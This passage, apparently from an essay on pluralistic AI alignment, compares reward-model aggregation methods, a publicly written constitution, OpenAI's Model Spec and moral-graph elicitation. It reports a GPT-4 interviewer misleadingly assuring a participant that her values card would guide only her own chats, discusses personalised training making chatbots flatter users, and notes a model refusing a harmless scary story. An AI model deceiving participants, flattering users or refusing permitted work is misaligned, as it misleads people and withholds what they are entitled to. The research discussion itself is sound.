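$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a 60/40 split, the fraction in brackets must be about 0.25. Many combinations of averages and spreads give this value, so the method needs comparisons with other replies to narrow them down.

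Suppose the model learns that each of replies A and B would score 9 out of 10 from the people who like it and 1 from everyone else. A's average is 5.8 and B's is 4.2. Reply C, which asks the user what has been helping, gets 5.5 from everyone. Standard training favours A, while a cautious developer who looks at the low end of each spread would choose C. That choice protects both groups from a reply they dislike, but nobody gets a reply they would score 9. The cautious approach also lets a small group that hates a reply block it.

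The researchers tested this caution on a dataset that mixes ratings for helpfulness with ratings for harmlessness, using requests designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 25% of cases. A model that kept a spread of possible scores and used the low end did so in 13%, and was only slightly worse at recognising helpful replies. The spread here came from two known goals, but a spread that comes from people, like a soft label, doesn't show who disagrees.

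A developer can also infer separate scores for each user, or for groups of users with similar tastes. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the model that best predicts that person's choices. It then retrains each model on its own raters and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. In a test with 60 raters of two types, this procedure sorted everyone correctly after four rounds. Real people would be harder to sort, because GPT-4 simulated these raters and the number of types was known in advance.

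If the sorting works on the replies about loss, each user gets the reply they want. But until the system has enough data on a new user, such as a grieving believer, it has to use the model trained on pooled scores, which favours A by 58 to 1.

When one model must serve everyone, Chakraborty and colleagues train it to maximise the score of the worst-off group $u$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r_u(y)]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

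If only A and B are available, with the same scores of 9 and 1 as before, the best option under this rule is to give each reply half the time, so both groups average 5. If C is available, the rule picks C, because both groups score it 5.5. Group size makes no difference, so 1% of users would have as much influence as the other 99%.

| Training | How often it gives A | A's supporters satisfied | B's supporters satisfied | All users satisfied |
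|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with $\beta=0.1$ | 98% | 98% | 2% | 60% |
| Matching the raters | 60% | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| Worst-off group, without C | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Scores for each user, if correct | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The worst-off rule performed better in the team's own tests than this table suggests. When one group supplied ten times as many simulated raters as the other, a single reward model predicted the smaller group's choices only 42% of the time, worse than guessing. A language model trained on the pooled scores beat its untrained version in 55% of comparisons by the larger group's standards, but only 45% by the smaller group's. Training for the worst-off group raised these figures to 57.5% for the larger group and 60% for the smaller.

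Some of the tastes in these experiments were easy to reconcile. In one experiment, the majority wanted cheerful film reviews and the minority wanted short ones. A review can be both, but a reply can't both offer religious comfort and leave religion out. The rule also assumes that a score of 5 means the same for one group as for another. Bradley-Terry scores don't guarantee this, because a group that chooses more consistently gets larger gaps between its scores, whether or not its members care more.

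### Groups as stand-ins for values

Ali and colleagues' data suggest that assigning users to reward models by nationality, gender or politics would often give them the wrong model, though it would be easier than learning from their choices. They measured agreement about toxicity within each group using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.38 for both women and men, 0.39 for liberals, 0.33 for conservatives, 0.35 for white participants and 0.44 for Black participants. A reward model for "conservatives" would average over people who disagree with one another nearly as much as raters in general do. Zhang and colleagues' survey also suggests that knowing someone's country would be little help in predicting which reply they chose.

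Demographic data are still useful for finding out which groups a model serves poorly. Kirk and colleagues simulated different panels of Americans choosing one model for everyone. Panels of 100 white people chose models that did well for the population as a whole but worse for people who weren't white. Developers can check for such harms by group without assuming that any given member shares the group's average taste.

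Recruiting varied raters also doesn't guarantee varied judgements. Peter and Devlin (2025) write in *Decentralising LLM Alignment* that people who label data under pressure tend to put what they think the client expects ahead of their own views. The Community Alignment team told raters to ignore what the company might value, but it also removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed quality checks. Most of the checks concerned attention and the quality of written explanations, which is reasonable, though a rater who fears removal may still give safe answers. Peter and Devlin add that such projects only consult people and give them no say in how developers use their answers. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) similarly observe in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that managers and clients often decide which values take priority in the labelling.

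### Flattery and missing reasons

Personal scores could make chatbots flatter their users. Kirk and colleagues warn that what people prefer may be bad for them, and give the example of participants who want chatbots to seem human despite evidence of harm. They did not test whether personal scores make this worse, but a simple calculation suggests they could. Suppose someone who often asks about quarrels with her aunt picks the reply that takes her side 60% of the time. If the developer trains a model on her choices alone, with the same penalty of 0.1 and equal starting odds, it will take her side 98% of the time. Training can therefore suppress a person's own second thoughts in the same way that it can suppress a minority's preferences in a group.

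Optimizing less strongly for high scores would help, as would limits that apply to every user, such as requiring the model to mention serious risks whatever the user's past choices. Such limits reintroduce some of the developer's own values, and developers would have to defend them to users who would rather the model agreed with them.

Even a consistent preference doesn't show why a person holds it. In PRISM, the qualities that people had called important beforehand only weakly predicted the reasons they later gave for choosing a reply. Length and layout also affected ratings, but together with other features of style they accounted for only 6% of the variation. Community Alignment includes the rater's explanation for 44% of its comparisons. One person liked a reply for "recognizing each child develops at their own pace". These explanations are in English, even from people who rated replies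 in Hindi or Portuguese, and people don't always know why they chose as they did. But the explanations contain information that can't be recovered from scores. One rater may pick a religious condolence message because she believes in God, and another because the alternative sounded like a greetings card. A reward model trained only on their choices would favor religious condolences for both.

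## Values written as text and as a moral graph

Developers can ask people for their reasons instead of inferring them from choices, but they then need a way to write the reasons down. Anthropic and OpenAI describe the values they want their models to have in ordinary prose. The Meaning Alignment Institute, a research group, has proposed a moral graph instead, a network of values in which arrows show which value people consider wiser in a given situation.

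### A constitution written by the public

Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaces many human judgements with a list of written principles. A language model chooses between two replies to the same request using a principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and its choices become data for preference training. Anthropic's staff compiled the list, or constitution, for its Claude models. In 2023, the company and the Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the public to write another. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment.

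The team recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region, and excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start. Participants added 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything a constitution could not affect, which left 275 statements.

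To avoid simply taking the most popular statements, the researchers had a program sort participants into groups that voted alike. It found two. The score of a statement $s$ is the product of the chances that a random member of each group $g$ agrees with it:

$$\text{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g}P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

Suppose one group is twice as large as the other. If 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one support a statement, it has 77% support overall but scores only 0.38. A statement with 90% support in the larger group and 85% in the smaller one scores 0.77. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would enter the constitution. The team chose this cut-off because it gave the public's constitution 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's.

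*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) still describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The score protects a minority that is large and distinctive enough for the program to find, but when there are only two groups, most minorities are hidden inside one of them. A minority that makes up 5% of a group can lower a statement's score by at most 0.05, even if all its members object.

The method also leaves out what people disagree about most. One statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both groups, so the constitution does not address that conflict. Huang, Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between principles to the model.

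About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appear in Anthropic's. The public's version puts more emphasis on objectivity and on access for disabled people. Anthropic's has four principles about not offending people from non-Western or less industrialised cultures, and the public's has no similar ones. The researchers put a statement about respecting non-Western perspectives to the vote, but it did not reach the final list. A vote among Americans may be fair to them but gives little protection to people elsewhere who use the same model.

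### What the public's constitution changed

The team trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did almost equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test that measures whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information. Human raters found Anthropic's model slightly more harmless, by 22 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons. The gap is only just statistically significant, and Huang, Liao and colleagues call the models equivalent.

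The public's model represented Americans' political opinions less well than Anthropic's did, by two to three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. This is probably because it more often declined to give an opinion on survey questions. People who want an impartial chatbot do not want it to answer as they would, so a developer can follow a public's wishes and move further from distributional pluralism.

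Some principles had effects that their writers may not have intended. One favours the response that is "least scary", and the public's model refused the researchers' request for a very scary story about death, while Anthropic's version wrote it. Whoever proposed the principle may have wanted to prevent threats rather than scary fiction.

A handful of examples can't show how closely a model follows its constitution, and the team had no direct measure of this. *C3AI* (2025) reports that, as of early 2025, nobody had investigated how closely such a model follows any specific principle. The unplanned differences in Claude's values between languages are another reason not to assume that a model follows its constitution.

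### How company documents handle disagreement

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that Anthropic's current constitution emphasises character and virtue, whereas OpenAI relies on principles and rules of action. Both approaches require interpretation. For example, to work out what a good person would say about the aunt, a model needs some idea of how good relatives treat one another.

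OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. It is now based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's values so that they can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that care includes following relevant social and professional norms. But the user's family and her friends have conflicting norms, and both sets are relevant to the aunt's remark.

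In another passage, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model risks paternalism if it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out consequences that the user has overlooked and help her reflect, but it should not treat its guess about what she will eventually decide as her decision. It could therefore explain that the aunt may mean well and that a sharp reply might be hard to take back, but it would write the reply if the user still wanted it.

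OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, from March 2026, explains this deference. If the company trained models to obey only instructions it considered good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Gabriel similarly worried about imposing one group's values on everyone. But deferring to users settles a disagreement only when the user is the person mainly affected. An employer who asks for a ranking of job applicants is making a decision that affects other people, so OpenAI's limits on harm have to protect the applicants, and setting those limits also requires moral judgement.

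Mowshowitz also points out that the five values often conflict, and that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases. Members of the public could help find better examples. In an earlier exercise, OpenAI asked people to rank replies to prompts where the ideal answer was subjective, then turned their rankings and reasons into proposed changes to the Model Spec. Unlike the Polis voters, these participants could see how a model might behave before saying what they wanted.

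### Interviewing people about what they attend to

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, argue that constitutions are too vague. One statement from the Polis exercise was "The AI should always do the right thing", which gives a model little guidance. A list of principles also doesn't specify which one matters most in a particular conversation.

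Their alternative, Moral Graph Elicitation, starts from the philosopher Charles Taylor's definition of values as criteria that people use in making choices and that are not merely instrumental. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the second criterion reflects something she cherishes.

To find such criteria, the researchers ask people what they pay attention to when they choose. Of two people who say they value honesty, one may pay attention to how strong the evidence for a claim is, and the other to whether her words match what she feels. The researchers write each value on a "values card", which has a title, a short summary and a list of what the person pays attention to.

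They tried the method on 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions a user might ask ChatGPT. One was about a ten-year-old who won't do his homework, and another was about the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. In the third, a Christian girl says she is considering an abortion and asks what she should do. A chatbot based on GPT-4 then interviewed them about what ChatGPT should consider in its answer.

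One participant first said that the girl should do what Jesus would want, and that abortion is murder. The chatbot asked about a difficult decision in her own life. She replied that in college she had once thought she was pregnant, and would have had an abortion because she was mostly concerned about herself. She said her faith had matured since then. When the chatbot asked what she attended to now, she mentioned other people's feelings, her own fear at the time, the full outcome of her actions, and guidance from the Bible.

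From these answers, the chatbot produced a card called "Religious Adherence", which asks ChatGPT to help users follow their religious beliefs. The participant accepted the card for Christian users but objected that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate her own. The chatbot assured her that the card would guide only its conversations with her. This was misleading, because the method combines everyone's cards into a graph meant to guide a shared model. Her final answer was "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her and ended the interview.

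### Which value is wiser

Building the graph requires judgements about how values relate. Klingefjord and colleagues count one value as wiser than another in a given context if someone who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second. This can happen because the wiser value clarifies what was important about the other, or because it balances the other against further concerns.

GPT-4 wrote short stories in which a fictional person moves from one value to another, and participants said whether the person had become wiser. In one story, somebody who relies on discipline becomes absorbed in astronomy and realises that curiosity leads to achievement with less strain. If most participants who judge a move agree that the person became wiser, the graph gets an arrow from the first value to the second for that context. Participants saw no gain in wisdom in moving between curiosity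 and a healthy family environment, so the graph has no arrow between them.

To find the leading values, the researchers used PageRank, the method that Google developed to rank web pages. In its standard form, a value $v$ has the score

$$R(v)=\frac{1-d}{N}+d\sum_{u\to v}\frac{R(u)}{L(u)}$$

where $N$ is the number of values, $L(u)$ is the number of arrows leaving $u$, and $d$ is usually 0.85. Each value passes part of its score along its arrows. Suppose there are three values, with one arrow from discipline to curiosity and another from curiosity to a third value, such as helping a child find his own reasons to work. After rescaling to add up to 100%, the scores are about 18%, 34% and 47%. The third value comes first, although nobody compared it directly with discipline.

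This lets a few people with unusual insight improve on a popular answer, whereas averaging would lose their contribution. It also assumes that if value B is wiser than A, and C is wiser than B, then C is wiser than A. Majority preferences can break this pattern, because a majority can prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C, which is one source of the problems that Arrow studied. The researchers found only one small cycle of this kind and ignored its arrows.

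PageRank also partly undoes an advantage of the graph by giving every value a number. The graph alone can leave two values unranked, like Raz's lawyer and clarinettist, by having no arrow between them.

### What the 500 Americans produced

The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Participants typically took 15 minutes, about 97% of them arrived at a card, and 89.1% felt the process represented them well. Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two Polis exercises with 300 people each, and their own method scored higher on every legitimacy question they compared.

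The paper describes another result, a figure of 89%, in two different ways. In the main text, 89% of participants agreed that their value had ended up in a fair position in the graph. In an appendix, 89% is the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. The second claim is much stronger, because a participant may think that her value was treated fairly and still believe that the majority was wrong.

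The researchers also hoped that people with relevant experience would have more influence than in an ordinary vote. In 60 interviews, participants mentioned that they had considered an abortion or had one. The value they expressed most often was "Informed Autonomy", though it came from only 22% of those interviews. As more people took part, it rose towards the top of the PageRank results but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. This is encouraging, but it is a single case.

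The researchers also tested whether the cards would suit new situations. Participants were just as likely to endorse a card from a different question (38.3% of the time) as one from their own (38.2%). The researchers take this as evidence that the values generalise. Many cards may also be so agreeable that they would suit almost any question, which is the fault the researchers find in constitutions.

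### What preferences and plain text lose

All three researchers later joined a larger group that argued more generally for structured representations of values. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) call for "thick models of value", which record what a value is about and why people hold it. The name alludes to thick concepts and thick description.

A preference ranking leaves out people's reasons, as the raters' choices between condolence messages did. For example, one group may defend free speech because open debate helps people find the truth, while another wants limits because some speech threatens people's dignity. Each group could answer the other's argument, but rankings alone make their disagreement look like a difference in taste.

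Rankings also lose the social meaning of acts. Where people greet one another by bowing, a bow shows respect, just as applause shows appreciation. Edelman and colleagues argue that preference models have to treat such acts either as rewarding in themselves or as a means to some benefit. Neither explanation captures the convention that makes a bow count as respect. A system that looked only at choices might infer that an Iranian guest who refuses rice twice out of politeness does not want any.

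Defenders of preferences can include an act's meaning in the description of each option, so that bowing to a colleague and bending to pick up a coin count as different outcomes. They can also exclude choices that people make because of addiction or false beliefs. Edelman and colleagues reply that each of these extensions brings in a judgement from outside the theory, because someone must decide what counts as a greeting or an addiction before a ranking can reflect it. This is a good reason to collect other information alongside preferences, but not to stop collecting preferences.

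Plain text can state reasons and describe conventions, so it draws a different complaint, that it can leave the relation between values unclear. Suppose a model has the instruction "be helpful" in its constitution, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The model could help the student pass by giving the answers, help the student learn by refusing, or explain the ideas without solving the problems. The instruction does not specify how helpfulness relates to learning or integrity. If a developer adds "but be safe" after an accident, the model may then refuse all medical questions.

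Values written as text can also be slogans. "Family values" can express a considered view about raising children or just signal which party someone supports, and a system that stores only the words can't distinguish the two uses.

### Four ways to add structure

Edelman and colleagues suggest four ways to decide what a system should record as a value or norm without first choosing a moral theory such as utilitarianism. The aunt's remark shows how they might work.

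The simplest approach is to restrict what a value can be about, as values cards do. An interviewer would ask the aunt what she notices before she speaks. If she watches for signs that her niece is unwell, the card would record that concern and leave out the rule that relatives may comment on bodies.

A system can also require that people in the community accept the convention and use it to guide their conduct before recording it as a norm. The Melbourne interviews could help establish whether they do. This requirement would exclude passing trends and written rules that people don't follow.

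The third approach tests whether a value or norm serves its purpose. Some philosophers think honesty became a value because it is useful from many points of view, and that a good norm is one people can justify to each other. The niece might accept a norm of mutual concern but reasonably reject one that lets older relatives comment on her body and forbids her to object.

Finally, a system can assess whether one value improves on another. If honesty and tact conflict, respect for the other person may be a basis for deciding when each should come first. If the aunt made a habit of asking before commenting, she might still show her concern while sparing her niece the discomfort. Moral Graph Elicitation combines this approach with the first.

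### Does "wiser" favour one kind of morality?

Klingefjord and colleagues say that their method needs no ultimate moral principle, because participants judge only whether a particular move from one value to another is a gain. Participants can answer "no" or "not sure". The method doesn't assume utilitarianism or any one religion, but it does assume that moral learning usually means finding a value that makes an earlier one unnecessary. Some traditions would not describe moral learning that way.

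In the abortion example, the "Religious Adherence" card joined a branch of the graph in which the winning value was "Faith-anchored personal growth". Under that value, ChatGPT should consider the girl's personal relationship with her faith and the importance of her conscience. For many believers, this is a deeper understanding of religion. Someone who thinks that God's commands bind people regardless of conscience would see it as a different religion rather than a wiser version of the same one. The format treats rules as stand-ins for something the person finds meaningful, which makes this second view hard to express.

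The stories may add bias, since GPT-4 wrote them to make each move look like a gain. One could easily reverse the astronomy story, so that someone follows one interest after another, finishes nothing and then discovers discipline. If a majority also judged that person to have become wiser, the direction of the arrow would depend on which story people read. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. The judges were all American, so the graph may also reflect American ideas about growth and autonomy.

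### What happens to a slogan

Removing slogans can help a chatbot find out what people care about, but the participant who used the slogan that abortion is murder was also claiming that a fetus has a soul and that killing it is wrong for everyone. Her card omits both claims, as well as her belief that other religions are false, even though she raised it three times. In effect, the interview applied the removal view to political and religious speech, and removed content along with the connotations of party or group.

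Klingefjord and colleagues call a statement ideological if it aims to justify one social order over another. That definition covers the slogan "abolish slavery", yet Edelman and colleagues use the rejection of slavery as an example of moral progress that a good model of value should recognise. Some of the most important moral claims are about how to arrange society, and a method that translates them into personal choices may lose their meaning.

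The researchers can reply that ChatGPT has to answer one frightened girl, not write an abortion law, so what people would attend to in talking to her may well matter more. They also found no link between how ideological a participant's first messages seemed and how well the participant later said the values on their cards expressed what they cared about. That counts in the method's favour, though people can be satisfied with a card that omits something they believe.

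Klingefjord and colleagues concede that the graph cannot resolve conflicts that are really about who wins and who loses. For these, they suggest voting or separate models for different groups.

### In defence of plain text

Edelman and colleagues admit that thick models are "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. The 2024 study covered three questions and produced a moral graph but did not train a model on it, so it can't show whether such training would lead to better advice. Developers have already trained working chatbots on written constitutions.

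The strongest argument for text is that capable models interpret it well. A model trained on thousands of discussions of cheating doesn't need a formal link between helpfulness and integrity to identify the problem with the exam. *C3AI* cites research in which a few general principles about the good of humanity were enough to produce relatively harmless assistants, though specific principles gave finer control. Edelman and colleagues accept that language models are remarkably good at interpreting instructions, but object that developers can't verify that a model has understood the relationships between values correctly.

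Moral graphs also depend on models' ability to interpret text. GPT-4 conducted the interviews, wrote the cards, merged similar ones and invented the stories. The cards are text, and some need generous interpretation. Under the "Igniting Curiosity" card, ChatGPT should attend to moments when the user's eyes light up, which it can't see in a typed conversation. Models that interpret text badly will introduce mistakes into the graph, and the case against constitutions is weaker if models can interpret text well enough to avoid this.

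Text can have structure too. Edelman and colleagues exempt law from their criticism because it includes precedents and procedures for interpretation. They count OpenAI's Model Spec as plain text, although it ranks sources of instructions, marks which defaults users can override and gives worked examples. A constitution could also record who proposed a principle, which groups rejected it and where it applies, such as in family conversations.

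A moral graph adds a record that people can check. If a model gives the Christian girl bad advice, a reviewer could look up which card it used, in what context, and whose judgements put that card first. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that telling a model to be "good" or "wise" might work, but nobody would know which values it was using, or whether they were only the most common ones in its training data. This matters for cultural connotation because a model can interpret "be respectful" fluently but still in an American way.
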